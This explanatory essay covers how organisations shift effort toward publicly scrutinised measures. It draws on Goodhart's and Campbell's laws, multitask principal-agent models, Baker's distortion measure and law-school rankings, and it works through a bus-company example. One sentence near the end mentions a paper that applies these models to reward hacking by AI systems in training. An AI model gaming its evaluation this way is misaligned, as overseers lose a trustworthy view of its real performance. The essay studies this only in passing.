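# How organisations shift effort toward a publicly scrutinised measure, and whether AI developers do it

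## What is effort diversion, and how can it be recognised?

Effort diversion occurs when an organisation shifts staff, money or attention away from work that outsiders do not follow and toward whatever improves a figure that they do. The figure might be a hospital's waiting time, a school's average test score or a factory's accident rate. Management scholars, economists and sociologists have described such cases since the 1950s, at first in government offices and Soviet factories. The same could now happen at companies that develop artificial intelligence, because outsiders judge these companies' safety partly by the results they publish.

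A scrutinised indicator is a published or widely discussed figure by which outsiders judge an organisation. Unwatched work is work that matters to overall performance but that the indicator does not capture. In an invented example, a town bus company employs twenty mechanics, of whom six deal with breakdowns on the road and fourteen inspect brakes and steering in the depot. The local newspaper begins a monthly report of the share of buses that finish their route within five minutes of the timetable. The manager dislikes the headlines and moves six mechanics from the depot to breakdown duty. Within a year punctuality rises from 78% to 91%. The newspaper does not report on the condition of the brakes, which eight mechanics now inspect instead of fourteen.

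Moving the six mechanics is effort diversion, and so far nothing shows that it did any damage. Harmful displacement is the narrower term for effort diversion that leaves overall performance lower than it would have been without the scrutiny. We can't observe what would have happened if the newspaper had printed no figures, and last year's performance is only a rough substitute. The effect on the brakes is a spillover, which is any change in unwatched work caused by effort on the indicator. Spillovers can be good. For example, mechanics who attend more breakdowns may notice worn parts that the depot inspections missed.

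### Gaming, honest reprioritisation and drift

Gaming means raising the reported figure by manipulating cases, definitions or records, without any real improvement. The bus company's dispatcher could leave cancelled buses out of the count, or log a bus that arrived seven minutes late as five minutes late. The mechanics would keep doing the same work, and depot inspections would continue as before. National Health Executive, a trade magazine, described a report on English hospital data that drew a similar distinction between effort diversion and gaming, using "tunnel vision" for excessive focus on the measured aspects of care and "gaming" for wilful manipulation of the data.

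Other writers use "gaming" more broadly. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, Bevan and Hood (2006) count any reduction in performance where targets do not apply as gaming. Their usage covers both effort diversion and false records, so findings of widespread "gaming" in two studies may refer to quite different behaviour.

Honest reprioritisation is harder to tell from harmful displacement, because the mechanics really do move in both cases. Suppose the manager had not known that more than a fifth of the buses ran late, and the depot crews had been inspecting every brake weekly when a monthly check would have caught the same defects. The newspaper has then exposed a real problem, and the manager has fixed it with little harm elsewhere. The duty roster would look the same if the brakes were now wearing out unnoticed. Even critics of targets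 allow for this possibility. Bevan and Hood (2006) wrote in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* that nobody would want to return to the waits that patients endured before the targets came in.

Statistical drift requires no reaction from anyone. If the newspaper started covering punctuality after the worst winter in a decade, punctuality would probably have improved the following year whatever the mechanics did, because extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean). A poor measure can also stop tracking what it stood for. For example, punctuality might have tracked passengers' satisfaction only because heavy traffic reduced both. Once the town builds a bypass, the two can stop moving together even if no manager tried to change either.

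### Where the idea comes from

Writers on the subject usually cite four sources, often as if all four made the same claim. The oldest is V. F. Ridgway's 1956 paper, *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*. According to a summary by Martin, an emeritus professor of accounting, Ridgway described public employment interviewers whose superiors judged them by the number of interviews they held, and who hurried through the interviews and placed very few applicants in jobs. He also described investigators with a quota of eight cases a month, who picked quick cases as the month ran out while some urgent and difficult ones waited. Production managers under pressure to set monthly records neglected repairs and maintenance, much as the bus company may have done.

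Ridgway doubted that more measures would solve the problem. With several measures, each person has to judge whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. A composite score, which combines the measures using explicit weights, reduces the temptation to sacrifice one area for another, but Ridgway reported that an Air Force composite had brought lower morale and antagonism between crews. He called quantitative measures useful tools but added that "the cure is sometimes worse than the disease". According to Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”*, that slogan probably descends from Ridgway's paper, although the paper was a warning and the slogan is used as advice.

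In his 1975 paper *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, Steven Kerr argued that many organisations reward the behaviour they are trying to discourage and don't reward the behaviour they want. In one of his examples, universities hope that professors will not neglect their teaching but promote them for their publications. Kerr blamed this partly on a fascination with objective criteria and partly on giving too much weight to behaviour that is easy to see. People now use his title as shorthand for a badly chosen metric, but his argument also applies where nothing is measured, as when a boss praises whoever stays latest.

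In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made two claims that are now known as Campbell's law. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell illustrated both effects with police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves. To raise the rate, officers could corrupt the figure by not recording complaints until they had solved them. They could also distort the justice process by helping a captured burglar get a lighter sentence in return for confessing to other burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

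Campbell was more cautious than the word "law" suggests. He said his claims held at least for the United States, and he called his evidence mostly anecdotal. He thought that the census and the cost-of-living index were relatively immune, and that achievement tests could be valuable if teachers aimed at general competence.

Goodhart's law began as an aside about monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, was concerned with Britain's problems with monetary control after 1971, which Goodhart (1984) discusses in *Problems of Monetary Management*. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will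 tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a later first-person account, he called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* records that she wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her sentence applies to every measure without exception, whereas Goodhart had described a tendency in the relationship between two economic quantities.

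Neither of them claimed that overall performance falls. If every bus company reached 98% punctuality, the figure would no longer help anyone choose between them, but passengers would still be better off. Support for the idea of harmful displacement has to come from Ridgway's cases and from the half of Campbell's law that concerns the activity itself. Ridgway and Campbell both relied on illustrative cases, which can show that harmful displacement happens but not how often.

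### What a met target can hide

Suppose now that the town council sets a target of 90% punctuality and the bus company reports 91%. Bevan and Hood argue that a met target is compatible with four different situations, and that the people who set it cannot tell which one they are in. Applied to the buses, the four are these:

1. All is well. Performance is what the council would wish in every respect, measured or not. The buses run on time and the brakes are sound.
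2. Measured performance is good, at the expense of unacceptably poor performance where nobody measures. The buses run on time and the brakes are failing.
3. The figures look fine, but the company's actions defeat the purpose of the target. Drivers arrive on time by driving past stops where passengers are waiting. Bevan and Hood call this "hitting the target and missing the point".
4. The company has missed the target, and ambiguous or invented data conceal the failure. The dispatcher has altered the log.

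The failing brakes are a case of harmful displacement only if they would have been in better order without the newspaper. Bevan and Hood give the example of an eye clinic that met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, after which some patients lost their sight. Altering the log is clearly gaming. Driving past stops is close to gaming because passengers gain nothing, although nobody has falsified a record. A company can be in several of these situations at once, with sound brakes at one depot and a falsified log at another.

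On this account, outsiders cannot tell whether to trust a reported figure because they do not know what kind of manager they are dealing with. Bevan and Hood describe four kinds. "Saints" disclose their own failures unprompted, and "honest triers" neither advertise their failures nor manipulate the data. "Reactive gamers" share the goals of those above them but game the system when they have reason and opportunity, while "rational maniacs" reject those goals and manipulate data to hide what they do. A council that knew it was dealing with a saint could trust the 91%. A council that did not know could send auditors, but in the English health service nobody audited the performance data systematically, and evidence of gaming came out largely by accident.

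A rising score alone is therefore not evidence that the service improved or that the brakes suffered, however suspicious its timing. Punctuality could have risen from 78% to 91% because the manager made a sensible change, because he took people the depot needed, because the dispatcher rewrote the log, or because the winter was mild. A flat score is just as uninformative, since bad weather could have cancelled out the benefit of the extra breakdown crews while the inspections still lapsed.

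### What the evidence has to contain

To show that scrutiny has harmfully displaced effort, a study needs to measure the work that isn't scrutinised, compare it with what would have happened without the scrutiny, and judge how much that work matters.

For the bus company, the measure could be the number of serious brake defects that an outside engineer finds per hundred buses. This differs from a held-out measure, which tracks the same goal as the indicator but is not what the organisation was aiming at. Journey times that passengers record on their own phones would be a held-out measure of punctuality. They would expose an altered log but would not provide any information about the brakes.

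Good measures of unwatched work are scarce, often because the work went unwatched for being hard to measure. Bevan and Hood divide the indicators of health care into a few "dials", such as waiting times, that can be read directly, and a larger group of "tin openers", such as death rates, that can only prompt further inquiry. A still larger area has no usable data at all. A study that finds no harm in the unwatched work it could measure therefore doesn't rule out harm in the rest.

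Timing matters as well. Brakes wear slowly, and a study that ends after six months may find nothing wrong.

The measure must also be one that isn't used to reward or judge people. Campbell noticed that people in Chicago distrusted the voting figures, despite elaborate safeguards, and trusted the census, which had few. He thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs and money, whereas hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. Saying that a measure is only for information may not protect it. Ridgway's most quoted point, according to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, is that people are likely to read even such a measure as a definition of what matters in their job. The best evidence on unwatched work often comes from old records kept by people who didn't know the records would be used to judge performance.

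The comparison is needed because brakes can deteriorate for reasons unrelated to newspapers. *Holding accountability to account* reports that Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon, in a 1938 book on municipal services, concluded that nobody could tell how much of the difference between cities reflected effort and competence and how much reflected the conditions under which agencies worked. Researchers have since found partial solutions, such as following similar organisations when only some of them come under scrutiny. But scrutiny can also affect the organisations that aren't subject to it. Bevan and Hood suspected that England's published hospital ratings had put pressure on the health services of Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no such ratings. When a comparison group feels the pressure too, the effect of scrutiny looks smaller than it is.

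Goodhart's remark rested on a comparison of this kind. He expected some monetary relationships to weaken anyway after the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme in the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. That is better evidence than a simple before-and-after story, but the banks had picked those measures because their past record looked unusually steady. Anything chosen for an unusually good record is likely to do worse afterwards, with or without pressure, so some of what Goodhart saw may have been drift.

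To illustrate the last requirement, suppose that a neighbouring town has similar buses and the same weather, but its newspaper prints no punctuality figures. Over the same year, its punctuality rises from 78% to 81% and its brake defects rise from 4 to 5 per hundred buses. In the scrutinised company, punctuality rises from 78% to 91% and defects rise from 4 to 9. If the company would have changed as its neighbour did without the scrutiny, then the scrutiny added 10 percentage points of punctuality (13 less 3) and 4 defects per hundred buses (5 less 1).

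Let *w* be the number of points of punctuality that people would give up to avoid one extra defect per hundred buses. The net effect of the scrutiny is then 10 − 4*w*, which is negative whenever *w* is greater than 2.5. From the same data, a commuter who puts *w* at 1 will conclude that the newspaper helped the town, while a safety engineer who puts it at 5 will conclude that it did harm. Ridley and Simon also encountered this difficulty, since most public services have several purposes and it is hard to judge how much weight each should get. A study that reports only the two changes has established a spillover, but whether that spillover is harmful displacement depends on *w*. The most useful thing a researcher can do is state the value of *w* at which the conclusion changes.

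## Why would an organisation neglect the work that nobody measures?

An organisation can care about all of its work and still neglect part of it once outsiders start watching another part. The usual explanation comes from agency theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party (the principal) can motivate another (the agent) whose effort it cannot see. The standard model had one agent doing one task. Stronger rewards produced more effort, and their main drawback was that they exposed the agent to bad luck. This model cannot explain why an agent would neglect one task for another, because it includes only one task.

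In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled an agent, such as an employee, who has several tasks. They wanted to explain why so many employment contracts specify a fixed wage, even where good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. One of their examples was the debate over tying teachers' pay to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill the basic skills on the test instead. They argued that a fixed wage would be better than pay based on the few kinds of achievement that tests can measure.

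### The multitask model

The agent decides how much effort to put into each task, and finds each additional unit of effort more burdensome than the last. The effort benefits the principal, who may not be able to observe the benefit directly. The principal observes a set of measures, each equal to some function of the agent's effort plus random error. The agent is paid a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. For example, a teacher might receive a salary plus a certain amount for each point of her class's average score.

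The agent adds effort to a task until the extra pay no longer outweighs the extra burden. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. For most of their results, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the burden depends only on total effort, which makes the tasks perfect substitutes. An extra hour of test practice then makes every further hour of work harder, whatever the teacher spends it on. A higher rate of pay for test scores raises the return on practice but not on other work, so she moves hours into practice.

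Suppose a teacher's tiredness depends only on how much she works in total, so an extra hour tires her equally whether she spends it raising test scores or encouraging curiosity. She will then do both only if an extra hour of each pays the same. If nobody can measure how well she encourages curiosity, she earns nothing extra for it, and she will keep doing it only if she earns nothing extra for test scores either.

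Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in work up to a limit, so the agent keeps working even when both rates are zero. On a fixed wage, she works up to that limit and is willing to divide her time as the principal prefers. Much of the argument depends on this assumption, because an agent who did nothing without a reward would have no unmeasured work to abandon.

If test scores depend partly on luck, a risk-averse teacher will want extra pay for the uncertainty, which makes it more expensive to reward scores. The best incentive for a task also gets weaker when the tasks that compete with it for her effort are harder to measure. Even a perfectly accurate arithmetic test might deserve little weight in a teacher's pay if no one can measure the rest of her work.

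### When a fixed wage is the best contract

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove their result about fixed wages with the example of a contractor who remodels a home. The homeowner can check whether the contractor finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Suppose the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the contractor ignores these qualities.

If the contractor gets a bonus for finishing on time, he puts all his attention into speed, and the job is worthless. If he instead earns less the better he keeps to the schedule, he ignores the schedule and also works less overall. If he gets a fixed price, he works as much as he is comfortable with and divides his attention as the homeowner wishes. The fixed price is the best of the three even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

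This could explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include incentives for finishing on time, even though delays are frequent and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often include them, and Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial buyers' ability to specify and monitor quality. Another plausible explanation, they acknowledge, is that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would void a completion clause.

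The proof assumes that the tasks are perfect substitutes and that the job has no value without the unmeasured task. Both assumptions are strong, and weakening them shows when pressure on a measured task helps and when it hurts.

### A worked example

In this example, an organisation takes the place of the employee and public scrutiny takes the place of the pay rate. The organisation chooses its effort on watched work, *e*₁, and on unwatched work, *e*₂, to maximise

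(*w* + *s*)*e*₁ + *w·e*₂ − ½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) − *k·e*₁*·e*₂

Here *w* is the organisation's own concern for the work, which is the same for both tasks. (In the bus example, *w* stood for the importance of brake defects relative to punctuality, which is β below.) The pressure of scrutiny is *s*, whether it comes from concern for reputation or something else. The squared terms mean that each task gets harder as the organisation does more of it, and *k* is how strongly the tasks compete.

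The organisation raises each kind of effort until the benefit of a little more equals its cost:

*w* + *s* = *e*₁ + *k·e*₂

*w* = *e*₂ + *k·e*₁

Scrutiny appears only in the upper equation. In the lower one, the benefit of unwatched work stays at *w*, but its cost includes *k·e*₁. If *k* is positive and *e*₁ rises, *e*₂ must therefore fall. The organisation does less unwatched work because that work has become more expensive, although it cares about it as much as before. Solving the two equations gives

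*e*₁ = *w*/(1 + *k*) + *s*/(1 − *k*²)

*e*₂ = *w*/(1 + *k*) − *k·s*/(1 − *k*²)

These solutions hold for *k* between −1 and 1, as long as neither effort would be negative. To value the output, let one unit of unwatched work be worth β units of watched work, so that output is *e*₁ + β*e*₂. This leaves out the cost of the effort. With *w* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, the results are as follows:

| Scrutiny (*s*) | Watched effort (*e*₁) | Unwatched effort (*e*₂) | Total effort | Output if β = 1 | Output if β = 3 |
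|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The organisation behaves identically in the last two columns. Scrutiny helps if the two kinds of work are equally valuable, but does harm if unwatched work is worth three times as much. Total effort rises in either case, so an outsider who counted hours would see the organisation trying harder.

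For the general condition, put the two solutions into the formula for output:

output = *w*(1 + β)/(1 + *k*) + *s*(1 − β*k*)/(1 − *k*²)

Each extra unit of watched effort adds 1 to output but displaces *k* units of unwatched effort, each worth β. Output therefore falls when β*k* exceeds 1. With *k* = 0.5, the break-even value of β is 2, and at that value output stays at 2.00 in all three rows of the table.

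If *k* is zero, the tasks don't compete and scrutiny diverts no effort. Raising *s* from 0 to 1 moves (*e*₁, *e*₂) from (1, 1) to (2, 1). If *k* is below zero, the tasks are complements, and scrutiny also raises effort on the unwatched work. With *k* = −0.5, the same increase in scrutiny moves the efforts from (2, 2) to (3.33, 2.67). This could describe a bus company whose mechanics fix breakdowns faster because they also keep good maintenance records.

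Holmstrom and Milgrom's own formula for the best reward has the same threshold. When the principal can measure only one of two tasks, the reward for the measured task should be proportional to

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and *C*₂₂ is how fast the unmeasured task's marginal cost rises with effort on it. In the worked example the expression is 1 − β*k*, which is negative when β*k* exceeds 1. Noise in the measure shrinks the best reward towards zero but cannot change its sign.

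Penalising people for doing well on a measure is rarely practical. A school that paid teachers less for higher scores would give them a reason to spoil the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if workers can lower their measured performance without losing anything, it may be best to attach no reward or penalty to the measure, even when it is perfectly reliable.

Their formula also includes the cost of effort, so there can be too much scrutiny even when it raises output. With β = 1 and no noise, the best level of *s* is 0.5. Output is higher at *s* = 1, but the cost of the extra effort cancels the entire gain compared with no scrutiny.

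The organisation's concern for its work, *w*, does not appear in the condition. If *w* doubles, the organisation does twice as much of both tasks before the scrutiny begins, but each unit of scrutiny still reduces the unwatched work by the same amount. Eliminating the unwatched work takes more scrutiny when *w* is higher, but an "honest trier", in Bevan and Hood's sense, could still divert effort as readily as a manager who cared much less.

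The condition also stops applying once no unwatched work is left, which happens at *s* = 1 in the example. More scrutiny then raises watched effort without displacing anything, and output starts to recover. With β = 3, output returns to its original 2.67 when *s* reaches about 1.67. Output can recover only because the example adds the two kinds of work together. If some unwatched work is essential, as brake inspections are for a bus company, extra punctuality cannot make up for skipping it.

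At *k* = 1, cost depends only on total effort, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model. Without scrutiny, the organisation does one unit of work in total and has no preference about how to divide it. With even the slightest scrutiny, it puts all its effort into the watched task. If β is 3 and the organisation had been dividing its effort equally, this shift cuts output from 2 to about 1.

### Baker's distorted measure

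The worked example assumes that the indicator records one task perfectly and misses the other completely. Most indicators respond to several activities, but in the wrong proportions. A test score might respond strongly to practice papers and weakly to class discussion, even if discussion helps students more. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, used a multitask model to describe any performance measure by two properties, distortion and risk.

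Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, derives the result for two tasks. Suppose that a unit of practice adds *f*₁ to what students learn and *g*₁ to their scores, while a unit of discussion adds *f*₂ and *g*₂. The teacher's cost of effort is half the square of each activity, and the activities don't compete. If she earns a bonus of *b* for each point, she does *b·g*₁ units of practice and *b·g*₂ of discussion. The bonus rate controls how hard she works, but the proportions depend only on what raises the score. The best bonus rate is

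*b* = (*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂)/(*g*₁² + *g*₂²) = (length of *f* / length of *g*) × cos θ

In this formula, the arrow *f* = (*f*₁, *f*₂) shows the mix of activities that raises learning fastest, the arrow *g* = (*g*₁, *g*₂) shows the mix that raises scores fastest, and θ is the angle between them. If the arrows point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the measure causes no distortion. If they are at right angles, cos θ is zero and paying for scores produces nothing of value. The ratio of their lengths only adjusts for scale, so a small bonus per point is enough when scores respond far more easily than learning does.

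*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that, when risk plays no part, the squared cosine of the angle is the share of the best possible surplus that the measure can deliver. If practice and discussion are equally valuable and the test measures only practice, the angle is 45 degrees and the share is one half. If discussion is three times as valuable as practice, the angle is about 72 degrees and the share is one tenth.

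A measure is useful if trying to raise it leads people to do valuable things. A measure can be highly correlated with what people care about and still fail this test, a distinction Gibbons credits Baker with making clear. A company's earnings and share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, but a manager whose pay depends on earnings can still neglect long-term work. Similarly, bus punctuality and passenger satisfaction may have moved together because of traffic, which doesn't tell us what happens when the manager starts working on punctuality.

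The same reasoning applies to gaming, which raises the measure without adding value and can even reduce value. In a case that Gibbons cites, managers at the food company H.J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. They produced steady earnings growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services, at some cost to the firm.

Baker's angle cannot by itself explain why an organisation would do less unwatched work than before, because the simple version assumes that tasks do not compete. Budde corrects for this by comparing the efforts the measure produces with the best possible efforts. In his example, only one task is valuable but the measure counts two equally, so the uncorrected share is one half. If the tasks are complements, the share rises to three quarters. In the worked example above, with β = 1 and *k* = 0.5, his correction lowers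 the share from one half to one quarter of the possible gain over having no scrutiny. An indicator's distortion therefore depends partly on the organisation it describes, and an outsider cannot determine it from the indicator alone.

### Evidence from pay and contracts

A business school is one of the few cases where researchers measured both tasks. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) cites a study of the University of Rochester's business school, which changed how it evaluated and rewarded its faculty in the early 1990s. Teaching improved significantly, while research output declined. This is what the model predicts when two tasks compete for the same people's time. However, the study only compares one school before and after the change, and it leaves open how much the lost research mattered.

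Incentives work well where nearly all the important work is measured. Gibbons describes a study of a car windshield installation company that switched from salaries to piece rates. Output rose, partly because installers worked harder and partly because the new scheme attracted more productive workers. Gibbons cautions that not all jobs are so narrow or so easy to monitor. Baskin's *In Nobel Prize lecture, lessons for managing employee incentives* reports that Holmström has also said pay for performance is better suited to stable industries and to jobs where success is easy to quantify.

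Most of Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence is indirect. They note that fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. In the model, strong incentives suit franchisees because they also gain from the long-term value of their restaurant. An employed manager with the same incentive might chase sales at the expense of that value.

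Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite research on electronics manufacturers, some of which used their own employees to sell in some districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor that a manufacturer would use employees was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. Both patterns suggest that employers expect strong incentives to draw effort away from unmeasured work. Neither measures the neglect itself, and employers could have other reasons for the contracts they choose.

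Employers can also reduce the problem by combining measures. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) reports that firms appeared to base car dealership managers' main bonus on the best measure available, judged by its risk, distortion and how easily managers could manipulate it. The firms appeared to use other measures to balance the managers' incentives across tasks. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric is well known for its piece rates, but according to Gibbons about half of a worker's pay there is a bonus based on a supervisor's view of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* treats such judgements as a way to offset the distortions of imperfect objective measures.

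Outsiders who scrutinise an organisation usually can't do any of this. A newspaper doesn't estimate β and *k* to decide how much pressure to apply, and it has no supervisor in the depot. It may print punctuality figures because they are available. The advice that employers should use weak incentives when important work is hard to measure is for a principal who controls the whole scheme, and public scrutiny often has none.

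An organisation can apply some remedies itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is best to put the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and the hardest to measure in another, with stronger incentives for the measurable job. The bus company could separate the jobs by giving the depot its own mechanics and forbidding the breakdown crew to borrow them. This would protect the inspectors' time, but both crews would still depend on the same budget. Outsiders could help by hiding or randomising the weight they give to each task.

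### What the model leaves out

The worked example assumes the organisation's resources stay the same, but bad publicity may persuade a council to pay for more mechanics. Suppose β is 3 and scrutiny of 0.5 has reduced output from 2.67 to 2.33. If the scrutiny also brings in enough money to cut the cost of any combination of work by an eighth, both kinds of effort rise by a seventh and output returns to 2.67. Unwatched effort would be only 0.38, compared with 0.67 before the scrutiny, but the diversion would no longer be harmful overall. Researchers who find less unwatched work therefore also need to establish whether the scrutiny brought in new resources, and how the organisation used them.

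The model also leaves out learning. The organisation makes a single decision and already knows what each kind of work costs and achieves. This rules out the bus manager who didn't realise how many buses ran late and corrected a real mistake after the newspaper exposed it. It also rules out mechanics who learn from breakdowns which brakes need attention, although their experience might gradually turn two competing tasks into complements. Learning could also make matters worse, because if experienced inspectors leave the depot and their skills disappear, moving the posts back a year later won't restore the inspections at once.

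The example also assumes that scrutiny puts the same pressure on every unit of watched work, but many targets have a threshold. Gibbons points out that a bonus for reaching a fixed level gives people no reason to work harder once they have passed it. A bus company with a 90% target might send its mechanics back to the depot when punctuality reaches 91%. It might keep them on the road if it were ranked in a league table, where another company could always overtake it.

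Finally, the model treats the organisation as a single decision-maker. That may be reasonable for an AI system in training, which *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats as the agent when it applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's and Baker's results to AI alignment. But a company contains people who disagree about *w*, β and *k* and feel different pressures. The headlines may worry the chief executive more than the depot engineer who sees the worn brakes. If the engineer can refuse to release mechanics, scrutiny may divert less effort than the model predicts. If the head of the breakdown crew can use the headlines to win a larger share of the budget, scrutiny may divert more. Both of them will also spend time arguing, which leaves less time for either task.

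## Why does public attention change behaviour when no money is attached?

A newspaper that prints a bus company's punctuality figures doesn't pay the company for running on time or fine it for running late. The effort model assumed that such scrutiny creates pressure but did not explain why. Some of the pressure may be indirectly financial, since passengers can buy cars and the council can give the next contract to another company. Managers may also dread blame for its own sake. The two motives are hard to separate, because managers who lose standing may soon lose their budgets or jobs.

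Public attention can change an organisation's priorities in four steps. An event or a ranking makes one figure prominent. The organisation's leaders fear blame or a loss of standing, so they start asking staff for that figure. Budgets, hiring and meeting time then shift towards it. At the bus company, the manager reads the headline, expects a call from the council and asks for a punctuality report every Monday. The weekly meeting now opens with that report and often runs out of time to discuss depot inspections. When a brake inspector retires, the manager advertises for a breakdown mechanic, perhaps without ever having decided that brakes matter less.

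The evidence for these steps is uneven. The publicity a ranking attracts is easy to observe, but evidence about the fear and the questions comes mostly from interviews in which people explain their own reasons. Statistical studies of rated companies usually compare a rating with what the company did afterwards, without measuring the steps in between. The best-known account of those middle steps comes from American law schools.

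### How law schools responded to their rank

The magazine U.S. News & World Report has ranked American law schools every year since 1990 and gives no prize to the winners. In the period that the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied, reputation surveys made up two-fifths of a school's score. The rest came from new students' test scores and grades, the share of graduates in work, and resources such as spending per student.

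*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) studies reactivity, the tendency of people to change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. Espeland and Sauder held long, open-ended interviews with deans, other administrators and professors at schools from different parts of the ranking. They also visited schools and spoke to prospective students.

*Rating the Rankings*, Espeland and Sauder's article for general readers in *Contexts*, describes how reactions to a new ranking range from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fears of dismissal. Most educators criticise the ranking's methods and resent its influence, but feel they can't ignore it.

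Schools also shifted money and staff time. They put more scholarship money into attracting applicants with high test scores, which left less for students in financial need. They spent money on glossy brochures for academics at other schools, who might later fill in the reputation survey. Careers offices grew in importance, but their staff spent much of their time tracking down graduates to record whether they had jobs, instead of advising students or meeting employers.

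Some schools also gamed the ranking. They gave their unemployed graduates temporary work around the date of the employment count, or moved students with low test scores into part-time programmes that the magazine left out of its calculation.

Espeland and Sauder explain these changes by two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a belief that may be false and their actions make it true. They found it at work in four places:

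- Applicants treat small differences in rank as real differences in quality. The higher school attracts stronger students, and their test scores raise its rank the next year.
- Academics and lawyers who answer the reputation survey know little about most of the schools on the list, so earlier rankings influence their answers.
- University administrators consult the rankings when they decide how much money to give their law school.
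- Schools reorganise themselves around the formula's idea of a good law school, and so come to resemble it.

The effect of a self-fulfilling prophecy depends on how strong the feedback is. If two schools are equally good, chance might still put one of them 2 points ahead. If the extra applicants, funding and goodwill it attracts reproduce half of any lead the following year, the lead shrinks to 1 point, then to half a point, and soon disappears. If they reproduce all of it, the lead becomes permanent, even though it arose by chance. Interviews can show that this feedback exists, but not how strong it is.

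The other mechanism is commensuration, which means expressing different qualities as amounts on a single scale. One law school might train public defenders for its own state while another sends its graduates to large firms in New York. Without a ranking, it is hard to say which is better, and few people would need to. A ranking might place one 34th and the other 71st, which discards most of what made them different. It also makes each school's position depend on all the others, so a school can fall without getting worse.

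Commensuration, the conversion of different qualities into a single number, helps explain why leaders start asking for one figure. A university trustee who can't judge the quality of legal education can still ask why the law school dropped four places in the rankings. The dean has to respond, and the most convincing answer is a plan to regain those places.

The interviews are good evidence of effort diversion but much weaker evidence of harmful displacement. The magazine ranked essentially every established law school, so there were no similar unranked schools to show whether law schools would have competed harder for strong applicants anyway. Deans who resent the rankings also have a reason to blame them for unpopular decisions. Espeland and Sauder also did not measure whether graduates became worse lawyers. Moving money from poorer students to high scorers obviously hurt the poorer students,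 but people will disagree about how to weigh that harm.

Several publications ranked business schools and often disagreed, so a school that did badly in one list could point to another. In *Strength in Numbers?* (2006), Sauder and Espeland argued that this gave business schools more room to resist any single ranking than law schools had. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of school differ in many other ways.

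### When an organisation adopts a policy and ignores it

Organisations can respond to outside pressure without moving many resources. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that society treats certain departments, programmes and procedures as signs of a properly run organisation. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, which brings resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not they make it work any better.

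This may explain why attention matters much more to some organisations than to others. A manufacturer whose customers can judge the product survives by making it efficiently. Schools, research units and government offices produce work that outsiders find hard to judge, so they depend more on outsiders' confidence. Meyer and Rowan add that this difference isn't fixed, because organisations and the people around them often redefine what counts as good work. One of their examples is a bus company that must serve required routes even if few passengers use them.

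Outside expectations often conflict with an organisation's work. A curriculum required by the government may not suit a school's students, and different outsiders may want incompatible things. An organisation could refuse to comply, but it would lose a source of support. It could admit that its official structure doesn't fit its work, or promise to reform, but either would undermine its current structure. If it tried to enforce every rule strictly, it would only create a public record of its own inefficiency.

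Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations escape the conflict by decoupling, which means keeping the formal policy while letting staff work in whatever way seems practical. Managers leave professionals alone, set vague goals and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan's examples are hospitals that try to ignore information on cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often cooperate by accepting credentials and broad assurances at face value.

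Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud, since staff who feel trusted may try hard to make things work. They took no position on whether decoupling does more harm than good. Their paper offers a theory with propositions for others to test, and does not measure how often organisations behave this way.

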